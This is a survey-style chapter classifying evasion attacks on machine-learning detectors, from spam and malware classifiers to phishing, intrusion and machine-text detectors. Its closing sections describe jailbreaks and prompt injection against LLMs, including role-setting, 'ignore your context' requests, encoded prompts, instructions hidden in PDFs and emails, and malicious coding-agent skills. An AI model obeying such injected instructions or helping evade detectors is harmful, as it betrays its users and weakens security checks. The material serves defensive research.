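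The attacker can get the spam message with two suspicious words past the filter by adding two innocent words or misspelling one suspicious word. If every change carries a penalty of 1, the misspelling is better because its total penalty is 1 rather than 2. If a misspelling carries a penalty of 3 because it puts readers off, adding the innocent words is better. The best evasion therefore depends on the penalties the attacker assigns to changes as well as the filter's weights.

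The sender can find the misspelling without knowing any weights. They start with the padded version, which passes, and try removing each added word, but the message needs both to pass. They then try replacing the two words with different single changes until they reach the misspelling, which also passes. Lowd and Meek proved that when a linear filter has yes-or-no features and every change counts equally, this kind of search always ends with a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

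This treatment asks how many changes and queries an attacker needs to evade a detector, rather than whether evasion is possible. A defender can then aim to make evasion harder, which is more realistic than making it impossible. It is difficult, however, to choose a cost function that reflects how hard evasion is for a real attacker.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of classifier

A study by the antivirus company Kaspersky, which PromptRiskDB dates to June 2021, is a clear example of how the levels of access work in practice because Kaspersky tied each level to a way of deploying a product. Its measurements of malware detection are now out of date.

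The researchers built a neural network similar to one in their products and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. It used static features, including file headers, statistics on each section of a program, and text strings. They set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and at that setting the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

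| Scenario | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole model, for example extracted from a program on the user's computer | About 89% of detected malware passed |
| Gray-box | The method of computing features, and the product's verdict on any file | Similar, after more steps |
| Black-box | Neither the model nor the features, because the company processes raw files on its own servers | Not tested |

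In the white-box scenario, the attack followed the gradient but could only add sections and strings to a file. Adding strings was enough to evade detection for 80% of the files. This is a version of the good-word attack that uses strings typical of harmless programs instead of innocent words. Kaspersky suggests the same remedy, a network without negative weights.

The 89% is an attack success rate. If it applies to the whole test collection, the network would have missed the original 40% plus 89% of the remaining 60%, or about 93%. Even that is not strictly an evasion rate, because Kaspersky expected most programs to keep working with the added sections but reports no test of whether the altered files ran.

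Kaspersky also looked for a single section that would help any malicious file evade detection. The best one, an average of the successful sections, worked on only 17% of files, and a set of several averages worked on 25–30%. Most of the success therefore came from tailoring the change to each file.

For the gray-box scenario, the researchers trained substitute networks with different designs on files not used to train the original. They labelled these files with verdicts from either the full product or the original network. Attacks developed on the substitutes worked against the original about as well as the white-box attack did, and sometimes better. Keeping the model on a company server therefore gave the defender little protection, as long as attackers could work out the features and scan files freely.

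Whether this scenario is gray-box depends on the taxonomy. Under Vassilev and colleagues' definition it is, because the attacker knows the features. The 2019 NIST draft doesn't list features among what a gray-box attacker might know, and it classes an attacker who sees only the model's outputs as black-box. By that definition, Kaspersky arguably did test a black-box attack. A report can avoid this ambiguity by stating that "the attacker could compute the features and scan any file."

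The results apply to one network. Kaspersky's products combine several models with other methods and send ambiguous cases to human analysts, so fooling this network would not by itself have got malware past a product.

### The objection from practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on attacks that criminals have little reason to use. Several of these researchers work in industry, and the idea grew out of a July 2022 seminar where industry participants repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

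As part of their evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues say in slides for a 2023 talk that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also found the crudely altered phishing pages among a commercial detector's uncertain cases. Most of the uncertain pages were not disguised this way but looked unlike anything in the training data.

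The phishing study covers only pages that the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack can push a page far past the threshold, so that the detector confidently calls it benign, and the researchers would not have examined such a page. The study therefore shows that crude methods work, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are absent. The slides' discussion of whether real attackers compute gradients ends with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

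The description of Facebook's spam defences challenges the usual categories more strongly. Facebook passes activity through several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. It designed the first layers to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The result depends on several layers and may come after a delay. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" because an ordinary user may not know whether, when or why it acted. A spammer whose post disappears two days later learns something, but much less than a decision-only query is assumed to reveal.

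The knowledge axis should cover the whole system, not only the model, because an attacker could have every weight of one classifier and still know nothing about the layers around it. Apruzzese and colleagues propose defining the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to that system. They also want researchers to account properly for the money and human effort involved. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

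Counting queries leaves out how long an attack takes, as a 2021 phishing competition shows. Participants had to get pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on expertise about phishing pages rather than on optimization. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's attack, even though it took more queries.

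*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this objection for network intrusion detection, where outsiders have no access to the model's gradients and operators don't build systems for outsiders to query. It considers simple changes that require neither gradients nor queries the more practical threat.

### Why test against the worst case?

White-box testing is useful even if fully informed attackers are rare, because they can do anything a less informed attacker can. A detector that withstands every white-box attack therefore also withstands weaker attackers, including those who later steal the model or build a good substitute. Passing a test against today's crude attacks doesn't show that a detector would withstand these attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to hold against attacks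 nobody has developed yet. New attacks bypassed seven of the nine defences it examined, all of which a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

The argument holds only if the attack is as strong as the attacker's knowledge allows, and a white-box test can easily use a weaker one. Several of those defences had only made gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, so standard gradient attacks failed even though the models were still easy to fool. Kaspersky's result suggests a milder form of the same problem. If attacks through a substitute sometimes beat the direct attack, the direct attack was not the worst case, even though it had complete access.

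The choice of which attacker to assume therefore depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Somebody deciding what to repair this month needs to know what criminals are doing now, and Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence is much more useful for this than a laboratory gradient attack. A claim that a detector is robust has to be tested against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

A more recent case shows that complete knowledge can also be realistic. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail checks attachments. After a quick scan for known malware, a model called Magika helps identify the file type so that Gmail can choose the right specialized scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights, so anyone could calculate its gradients. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers made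 Magika misidentify 90% of malicious files. Gmail sends a misidentified file to a scanner that doesn't check for its kind of malware.

The 90% success rate was against Magika, not Gmail as a whole, although the researchers confirmed with Google's help that some samples got through the entire pipeline. They were working with permission, so the case doesn't refute the claim about real attackers. It weakens the economic argument behind that claim, because here a gradient attack on the router was easier than disguising malware from a specialized scanner. Nasr and colleagues also caution against judging how hard an attack is by the number of changes it makes. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so changing a thousand bytes serves the attacker as well as changing ten, provided the file still works.

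Google has since deployed a defence that relies on a small set of secrets, much as encryption relies on a secret key. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. That figure assumes the attacker does not have the secrets, so it would not apply to an insider who has them.

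## Classifying attacks by what is changed

A taxonomy based on the attacker's goals, knowledge and access doesn't distinguish padding a spam message from misspelling a word in it. To distinguish them, a taxonomy has to describe the change itself, either to the message (the problem space) or to the numbers computed from it (the feature space). The two descriptions don't always match, because many sets of numbers don't correspond to any working file or readable message.

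### Numbers that no file can have

A gradient attack produces a list of new feature values. In image recognition, the attacker can turn these values back into a picture because the features come so directly from the pixels. This is harder with software. If a detector records the size of a program and of each of its sections, the attack may produce a section size larger than the whole program, which is impossible. Text has a similar problem. Deleting "account" and "password" from a phishing email may lower its score, but may also remove the attacker's request to the reader.

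*Tarallo* (2025) and *PhantomCall* (2026) warn that an altered feature vector may not correspond to a program that runs. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that represented each Android app as a list of up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features. The benchmark it used has separate tracks for attacks that alter these lists and those that alter real apps. The survey *SoK* (2023) gives a similar warning about network intrusion detection, where most attack methods were not designed around the rules of network protocols and may produce unrealistic traffic.

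An attacker can avoid the problem by changing the real file and then computing its features. But *Phantomware* (2026) points out that there may be no version of the file that both works and evades the detector, in which case no search method can find an evasion.

### Four constraints on the attacker

*Tarallo* builds on the formal account in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). A feature map φ turns an object z, such as a file, into a feature vector x = φ(z). The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to the object, so the model receives φ(T(z)), the feature vector of the altered object. The attacker looks for the sequence that makes the model most likely to give the wrong answer, subject to four constraints.

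*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues only added code to Android malware in their own attack, because removing code might break the malicious part.

*Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still performs its intended function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on tests that the altered object must pass, and a claim that altered malware "still works" depends on the quality of those tests.

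*Plausibility* means the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically and often requires a user study. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) found that three of the four alterations it examined deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack survives any automatic clean-up before the item reaches the model, such as the removal of unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues require the clean-up to leave the altered item unchanged, which seems too strict. A spam filter that converts all text to lower case changes almost every message, but this does not undo an attack that relies on added words. Requiring that the detector still misses the item after the clean-up would be enough.

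Checking attacks against these constraints can reveal weaknesses that the evasion rate doesn't measure. One earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs. The app kept working, but a defender could remove permissions that its code never used. Another moved code around inside apps and broke most of them.

### Side effects

Suppose the attacker wants to change the features from x to x + δ. Making the change in a real file usually requires other changes to keep the file valid. A new function may need a library, for example, and the library has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features* and write them as η:

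η = φ(T(z)) − (x + δ),

which rearranges to

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The features of the altered object are the original features, plus the intended change, plus the unintended changes (η). This equation is true by definition, but it is useful because in software η is often not zero, and the attacker generally can't calculate its effect in advance. The same added code can have different side effects in two programs, for instance if one of them already contains a library that the code needs.

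In a hypothetical example, a detector scores apps on six yes-or-no features and flags any app that scores 3 or more. A malicious app sends text messages and contacts an unknown server, so it scores 5. The attacker considers adding either a map screen that shows the user's position, which requires permission to read the phone's location, or a help screen, which requires a common library.

| | Texts | Server | Map | Location | Help | Library | Score | Result |
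|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +3 | +2 | −3 | +2 | −2 | −1 | | |
| Original app, x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | flagged |
| Map, x + δ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | passes |
| Map, x + δ + η | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | flagged |
| Help, x + δ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | flagged |
| Help, x + δ + η | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | passes |

The map looks better in feature space, but the detector catches the working app that contains it. The help screen doesn't lower the score enough by itself, and it evades detection only because of its side effect.

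Pierazzi and colleagues dealt with side effects by measuring them beforehand. They cut fragments out of benign apps, along with the code each fragment needed, and put each one into a nearly empty app to see which features it added. They discarded fragments that made an app look more malicious overall. They inserted the useful ones into malware behind opaque predicates that are always false, so the new code never ran. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes this kind of transplant as still the most established way to satisfy the constraints on Android.

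The attack worked on every app the tool could process without an error, even against a detector hardened to make attackers change more features. The hardening forced attackers to add more features, but one fragment can add many at once, so the altered apps were not much more unusual than those that evaded the ordinary detector. Counting changed features therefore overstated how much protection the hardening gave.

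Two theorems connect changes to feature vectors with changes to real files. An evading file can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector also evades the detector, because the evading file's own features result from such a change. The converse holds if the attacker can also reproduce any permitted feature change exactly in a real file. Images nearly meet this condition, but software generally doesn't.

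A defender can therefore use feature-space tests to rule attacks out, but an evading vector still has to be turned into a real file before it counts as an evasion. A test also covers only the changes it permits. If it lets the attacker change at most 20 features, it can't rule out an attack in which one transplanted fragment changes 50.

### Five operations

A simpler classification groups attacks by how the attacker changed the text of a command. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, studied the hand-written rules that companies use to search their computers' logs for signs of an attack. For 292 public rules about programs starting on Windows, they looked for commands that did the same thing as the ones the rule detects but didn't trigger it. They fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, using five operations: insertion, substitution, omission, reordering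 and recoding.

They drew up the list for rules, which usually match an exact piece of text. A learned detector may react differently to the same changes. Their own learned detector, AMIDES, can be used to check this because they describe how it turns a command into features. It deletes certain punctuation marks, splits the command into words, discards long numbers and ignores word order.

| Operation | Example | Effect on AMIDES's features |
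|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add quotation marks that the program ignores | None, because it deletes them |
| Substitution | Use an option's full name instead of its abbreviation | Replaces one word with others |
| Omission | Leave ".exe" off a program's name | Removes one word |
| Reordering | Swap two options | None |
| Recoding | Write an internet address as one large number | Removes the address, because the number is too long |

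Two of these examples each defeat a rule but can't affect AMIDES. Recoding does affect it, and the step that discards long numbers makes the loss worse.

Uetz and colleagues tested AMIDES on 512 commands that evaded the rules. It caught 358 of them, or 70%, and raised no false alarms on about 74 million benign events. They don't break the result down by operation, so readers can't tell which operations account for the 154 misses. They also wrote the commands to evade the rules, not AMIDES, so the test doesn't show what an attacker targeting AMIDES could do.

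Such an attacker would probably use another form of insertion, which adds harmless text to outweigh a suspicious word. This may work against a learned detector, but a rule that looks for the word finds it no matter how much text surrounds it. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add terms common in benign commands. They did not test this, but consider it difficult because an attacker has only one chance to avoid detection. "Insertion" therefore covers both breaking up a pattern and outweighing it, and only breaking it up matters much for rules.

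The other operations also work against learned detectors, but how well they work depends on the features a detector uses. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) altered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's data and demands money, and tested several existing detectors on it. One did worst when the researchers replaced instructions with equivalents or packed the program. Another relied on timing and did worst when they inserted idle periods. A third relied on the order of steps in the program and did worst when they reordered independent calls to the operating system. Reordering, which AMIDES does not register, cut that detector's accuracy to about 59%.

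The categories also fit a newer list reasonably well. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) uses 11 transformations to test whether detection rules still detect altered attacks. Adding junk parameters or comments is insertion, changing the case of a header is substitution, and percent-encoding, which writes characters as numeric codes, is recoding. None of the 11 is an omission. Writing a command with its full path is harder to classify because it both adds text and replaces a short name with a long one.

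This ambiguity is inherent in the scheme, because any substitution or reordering can also be described as an omission followed by an insertion. Pierazzi and colleagues avoid the problem by using only addition, removal and modification, and defining modification as a combination of the other two. Their scheme is simpler but less informative about how to undo a change.

### The stage at which detection fails

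A taxonomy can also classify attacks by the part of the detection system they defeat. *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems*, by Corona, Giacinto and Roli, classifies attacks by tactic and describes the weaknesses they exploit at different levels of the system. For detectors in general, six stages are enough to describe the system: collection, parsing, feature extraction, the model, the threshold and human review.

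Attacks on collection keep the revealing evidence from reaching the detector. AMIDES, for example, can't catch an attacker who injects code into a running program if this leaves no trace in the logs. The broken model files on Hugging Face exploited parsing. Misspelling a suspicious word defeats feature extraction, and adding innocent words defeats the model.

Every successful evasion ends up on the benign side of the threshold, so an attack belongs to this stage only if it moves the threshold itself. By default, AMIDES sets its threshold just above the highest-scoring benign event in its training data. An attacker who got one high-scoring command into that data might therefore raise the threshold for every event, which would be impairment through poisoning. Uetz and colleagues found that detection fell when they mixed 10% to 30% of their evasions into the benign data, but the experiment doesn't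 separate the effect on the threshold from the effect on the model.

Human review is the last stage, and RedHerring's false alarms are aimed at it.

One attack can involve several stages. The blurred phishing pages, for instance, involve feature extraction, the model and human review. Testers can assign stages by running the original and altered items through the system side by side, then recording where the evidence of malice first disappears or loses its effect and which later stages fail to recover it.

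### A taxonomy built from network operators

*Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations* (Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues, 2018) shows how a classification by operation can be tested. Its detectors use statistics about each TCP connection, such as the sizes and timing of its packets, and don't read the contents of the traffic. TCP resends lost packets and puts late ones back in order, so an attacker can disturb a connection considerably and still deliver the same data.

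The researchers altered connections in seven ways. They delayed, dropped, corrupted, duplicated or reordered packets, split the data into smaller packets, or combined several of these methods. Varying the settings gave 17 variants, and the researchers left out combinations that made the attack fail. They attacked six vulnerable services, producing 162 unaltered malicious connections and 478 altered ones.

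Five classifiers trained on legitimate traffic and unaltered attacks were all worse at detecting the altered attacks, by about 8 percentage points in the best case and 67 in the worst. The disturbances affected some features far more than others. For one classifier, 99% of altered attacks differed from the unaltered ones in the variation of their outgoing packet sizes, but only 35% differed in the number of recent connections between the same computers. Delaying packets isn't an attempt to change one particular feature, so separating intended changes from side effects makes little sense here.

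Homoliak and colleagues then left out each operator in turn, training the classifiers on the others and testing them on the one left out. Average detection was about 98% or higher for six of the seven, which suggests that most operators are not separate problems for the defender. The exception was splitting data into smaller packets, at 81%. Even when the training data included other packet sizes, the classifiers detected only 65% of attacks that used the smallest packets.

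This is probably because most of the features depend on packet length. For these classifiers, the seven operators behave more like two groups, splitting and everything else. A classification by affected feature would have predicted this better than one by operator. However, the evidence is limited because some operators had only 30 test connections, and the combinations were not entirely new to the classifiers, which had already been trained on delay, loss and damage separately.

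Homoliak and colleagues place their attacks in the "measurement phase" of Corona and colleagues' taxonomy. The side-by-side comparison would put most of them at feature extraction, because the sensor records the disturbed traffic correctly but the statistics computed from it no longer resemble a known attack. Both labels are defensible, but only the more specific one, feature extraction, points to better features as a possible defense.

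### What the classes predict about defences

A detector can counter some operations by converting every item to a standard form before computing its features. If the original and altered versions become identical, they must get the same score. Decoding percent-encoded text counters recoding, and sorting a command's options counters reordering. Deleting ignored punctuation, as AMIDES does, counters one kind of insertion.

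This *normalization* doesn't help against mimicry. The innocent words in a padded spam message are already in standard form, and the filter can't identify which ones the spammer added. The normalizer also has to interpret each item exactly as the target will, or it creates the kind of mismatch that Ptacek and Newsham described. Homoliak and colleagues add that attackers can overload devices that normalize network traffic. They suggest instead training the detector on disturbed attacks, which raised detection to at least 97% for all five classifiers when they also chose the features again.

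Defenders can also treat the alteration itself as evidence of an attack. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (2024) trains a model to recognize commands with odd capitalization, unnecessary spaces or ignored characters. This makes sense if honest users rarely write such commands, but it could repeat the mistake of detectors that treated every packed program as malware.

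A model in which extra features never lower the score defends against attacks that add content, but it can make detection less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues report that in earlier work on Windows malware, this defense produced many false positives and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13%. They also leave open whether an attacker could evade such a model by transplanting a small amount of malicious code into a benign app.

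The operation alone often isn't enough to choose between these remedies. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) describes attacks that add sections to a Windows program so that its statistics resemble those of benign software. These attacks use both insertion and mimicry, so deleting ignored characters would not stop them. Recording the stage as well distinguishes ignored quotation marks, which interfere with parsing or feature extraction, from benign-looking sections, which mislead the model. The Android transplant needs two labels because the added code misleads the model, while the opaque predicates keep a clean-up from removing that code.

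A more ambitious defence is to choose features that attackers can't easily change by any operation. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) selects such features of Windows programs by hand and assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. That assumption is reasonable for a criminal who has bought a finished program, but the malware's author has the source code and can change features that would be very difficult to alter in the finished file.

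## How the classes differ between kinds of detector

An altered item must still do its job, and that job differs between kinds of detector, so the changes an attacker can use differ too. A phishing page must fool a person and send the attacker the password. Machine-written text must keep its meaning, and the language model behind a filter must be able to interpret a prompt that gets past it. A family of attacks that is easy to use against one kind of detector may therefore be useless against another.

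### Malware: the program has to run

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for testing classifiers of any kind. The user lists the changes that keep an item valid, and the toolkit looks for a sequence of them that changes the classifier's answer. It treats this as a search through a graph in which each node is a version of the item and each edge is a permitted change. One of its methods scores the versions one change away from the original, keeps the best few, and repeats from those until the classifier's answer changes or the toolkit reaches its limit on changes.

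For Windows malware, the researchers permitted six changes: packing or unpacking the program, adding sections, renaming sections, adding imports (references to outside libraries), removing debugging information, and appending data to the header. The classifier they attacked was trained on the EMBER collection of Windows files and labeled 97% of test files correctly. From 93 malware samples that the classifier had detected, the toolkit produced 38 altered versions that were classified as benign, a success rate of 41%, using at most three changes each.

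The researchers then submitted the 38 files to the scanners on VirusTotal. The average detection rate was 58%, compared with 82% for the original files. The lowest rate fell from 50% to 6%, while the highest went from 90% to 91%.

The extremes are harder to interpret than the averages. Eykholt and colleagues take 6% to be the share of files that the worst scanner flagged. But three of the six scanners they list individually caught 100% of the originals, which is impossible if the best scanner caught 90%. The extremes may instead describe files, so that 6% would be the share of scanners that flagged the least conspicuous file. The individual results show that the attack transferred unevenly. One scanner's detection rate fell from 100% to 56%, while another's fell only from 60% to 58%.

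VirusTotal's scanners combine learned models with signatures, so the drop doesn't measure learned detectors alone. The case study also describes no test of whether the altered files ran, relying instead on changes meant to keep the programs working.

A second experiment in *URET* concerns the domain names that some malware generates automatically to find its control server. An attacker has much more freedom here, because almost any string of letters and digits makes a valid name. Changing at most three characters reversed the classifier's output for 85% of names. Computing an ideal feature vector first and then looking for a name to match it worked for only 56%, probably because some of the vectors didn't correspond to any name.

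The same problem affects defenders who retrain a detector on attacks. The original classifier correctly labeled 92% of ordinary names and 19% of altered ones. Training it on altered feature vectors raised accuracy on altered names to 29% but lowered accuracy on ordinary names to 82%. Training it on real altered names raised accuracy on altered names to 45% and left accuracy on ordinary names at 92%. Training worked better with examples that could exist as names, although the classifier still mislabeled more than half of the altered names.

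In the 2026 ransomware experiments, the effect of a change likewise depended on the detector. Since 2025, attacks have also targeted Gmail's file-type model and AI analysts. Text addressed to an AI analyst is a new family of malware evasion, because it can only work now that some detectors read and follow language.

### Phishing pages: the page has to look right and work

An adversarial image only has to look the same, and altered malware only has to work the same. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, point out that a phishing page has to do both. They attacked the phishing filter that Google had built into its Chrome browser, which used 2,130 rules based on 995 features. The features included particular words, the presence of a password box, and the share of links leading to other sites. A rule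 contributed its weight only if the page had every feature in the rule. The filter added up the contributions to get a sum x and converted it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ).

It flagged a page at 0.5 or above, that is, whenever x was at least 0. Apart from this conversion and the combined features, it worked like the linear spam filter.

Out of 3,000 phishing sites, the filter caught 305. The researchers altered each of these for three kinds of attacker: one who knew the rules and their weights, one who knew only the rules, and one who could see only the score. All 305 pages got through in every case, and their screenshots were identical to the originals. An attacker who knew the weights usually had to change one or two features. One who saw only the score could get 298 pages through by modifying existing elements, but had to add at least 543 new elements to each of the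 other seven.

The filter caught about 10% of the sites before the attack and none after it, so the practical loss was smaller than the 100% success rate suggests.

The researchers then tried the altered pages on TrafficLight, a product from the security company Bitdefender. It had caught only 32 of the 305 originals, so the comparison is small.

| What the attacker knew about Google's filter | Altered pages that got past TrafficLight |
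|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 16 of 32 |
| Scores only | 26 of 32 |

The attacker who knew the most about Google's filter did worst against Bitdefender's TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues suggest that full knowledge led to very small changes that affected only Google's rules, whereas an attacker working from scores changed much more of the page. They couldn't check this because Bitdefender doesn't publish how TrafficLight works. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a taxonomy of attacker knowledge as a ranking of attack strength, since white-box attacks are the strongest only against the detector whose details the attacker has.

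Some of the filter's weakness was easy to remove. The researchers could get every site past the filter by manipulating only rules that depended on a single feature. Disabling those rules changed the scores of 89 sites but did not change the verdict on any of the 305 phishing sites or 15,000 legitimate sites. The researchers also proposed comparing the structure of each new page with that of recently caught phishing pages. This method recognized all 915 altered pages, but they compared each one with its own original, so the result applies only if the defender has already caught the original.

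These figures describe a filter from 2020 and can't be applied to current browsers. The requirement that every pixel stay the same was also stricter than a criminal needs. A test that permits only invisible changes would leave out the visible cropping and blurring that real attackers use.

### Machine-written text: the meaning has to survive

A detector of machine-written text classifies text by its origin, not by whether it is harmful. The text has no hidden function to preserve, so an alteration is valid if readers still get the same message.

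*RAID* covers 11 attacks that require neither knowledge of the detector nor queries to it. Some change characters, by substituting look-alike letters, swapping upper and lower case, or inserting ordinary or invisible spaces. Others change words, by using synonyms, misspellings or British spellings, or by deleting articles such as "the". The other three attacks are adding paragraph breaks, shuffling the digits in numbers, and having another model paraphrase the text. The researchers made only a small share of the possible changes in each text and checked by hand that the results were hard to notice.

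Whether an attack preserves meaning is a better check than whether it is inconspicuous. Shuffling the digits in a news report is inconspicuous, but it makes the report false. Most of the 11 attacks preserve meaning, but digit shuffling does not.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts. For six of the detectors, the table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each one caught at that threshold.

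| Detector | Unaltered | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (GPT-2) | 56.7 | 21.3 | 79.4 | 72.9 | 39.5 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 59.8 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 80.3 | 78.0 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 78.6 |

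Look-alike letters did the most damage overall, and they nearly disabled Originality, the best of the six detectors on unaltered text. GPTZero was hardly affected, possibly because it converts such letters back to normal before scoring a text. The researchers could not confirm this because GPTZero is a commercial product and they had no access to its model.

Replacing words with synonyms hurt some detectors and helped others. GLTR and Binoculars, which measure how probable a text is according to a language model, both lost more than 30 points, presumably because an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable. RoBERTa-Large and Originality caught more texts than before. The researchers attribute RoBERTa's improvement to its training on text from GPT-2, because the synonyms came from BERT, a model from the same period trained on similar data. The replacements probably made the text look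 more like what the detector had learned to flag. In Lowd and Meek's study, random dictionary words likewise made spam easier to detect.

No ranking of these attack families would hold for all six detectors. RADAR, which was trained on attacks, lost at most 12 points to any attack in the table, but it was less accurate than Binoculars and Originality on unaltered text.

Some of the largest drops in detection came from the settings used to generate the text. A repetition penalty, which makes a language model less likely to reuse words it has already written, reduced detection by up to 38 points. The detector Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most probable next word. It caught only 0.1% of the articles by Mistral, a smaller model, when Mistral chose words at random according to their probabilities and used a repetition penalty. A classification by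 operation has no entry for this because there is no original text to alter. The user may also have chosen the setting to get livelier prose, not to evade a detector.

RAID's generators range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The testing platform MGTEVAL is newer (2026), but it mainly reports attack success rates, which readers can't compare directly with RAID's figures. RAID also predicts that developers will tune their detectors to the attacks in any public benchmark. A detector tuned this way could do well on all 11 of RAID's attacks and still fail against others.

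### Filters on prompts: the model has to understand the request

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses "evasion" more broadly than the strict sense. Its *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) defines evasion attacks as "specifically crafted inputs that shift the model's output", which doesn't require a detector. *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the agency published guidance in November 2025 that applies the term to prompt injections and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak of a chatbot therefore counts as evasion in BSI's terms even if the chatbot has no filter to detect it.

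When a filter sits in front of a model, an attacker has to get a request past the filter in a form the model can still interpret. Scrambling a prompt until neither system can interpret it may get it past the filter, but the model can't act on it.

BSI's summary, reproduced in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), lists six ways these attacks vary: the objective, the mechanism, whether and how the attacker obfuscates the attack, where it enters the system, which component it targets, and the attacker's position. The list combines the two approaches to classification. Objective and position describe the attacker, mechanism and obfuscation describe the change, and point of entry and target component describe where in the system the attack takes effect. Listing obfuscation separately from mechanism is sensible because an attacker can send the same request in plain language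 or in code.

Hussain's *BSI*, a post on a technology company's blog, gives a second-hand account of the classes. *Coherent* attacks use normal sentences, for example to give the model a role, tell it to ignore its context, or influence it gradually over several messages. *Incoherent* attacks use text that means nothing to a human reader, including encoded requests and computed strings of characters added to the end of a prompt. The post separately describes how attackers may hide the text of an attack in an invisible font, in a file's metadata, or inside an archive.

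The distinction between coherent and incoherent text is more useful to a person reading prompts than to someone repairing a filter, because incoherent texts can need different defences. An operator can decode an encoded request and filter the result, but decoding does not help with a computed string, which has no meaning to recover.

Encoding works only if the model can decode the request and the filter can't. Ptacek and Newsham described the same mismatch for network traffic, where the destination plays the role of the language model. Installing a more capable model behind the same filter can therefore make the filter weaker, because the new model may understand encodings that the old one did not.

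Some attacks are spread over several messages, and a filter that scores each message separately may flag none of them. To detect these attacks, the operator has to score the whole conversation. There is also no single altered message to compare with an original.

Some attacks arrive outside the user's prompt. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, attackers hide instructions in websites, emails and code files, and the agency, BSI, warns that even leading AI companies struggle to defend against this. PDFs are particularly difficult because, as Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) show, the text a program extracts can differ arbitrarily from what a person sees on the page, even if the file uses only standard features of the format. A human reviewer who opens such a file therefore can't verify what the model receives.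 The same technique would undermine a detector of machine-written text, which might score different words from the ones a teacher reads.

BSI compiled its guidance from public sources and doesn't measure how often any of these attacks succeed. The agency checked that the recommended countermeasures exist in available tools, but this doesn't show how well they work. It also acknowledges that its list is incomplete. Many of the measures Hussain describes limit what the model may do, or separate the model that reads untrusted material from the one with access to important systems. These measures don't involve detection, so they are useful when a filter has missed something.

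### Add-ons for AI agents: the agent has to obey

Coding agents are language models that can run commands on a user's computer. Users extend them with *skills*, packages that contain a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 98,380 skills listed by two community registries in January 2026. An attacker has to persuade a person to install a malicious skill and an agent to follow it. Attackers didn't have to evade a detector to get a skill listed, because neither registry vetted its entries.

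The researchers first searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 skills. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills searched. The registries later removed all 157.

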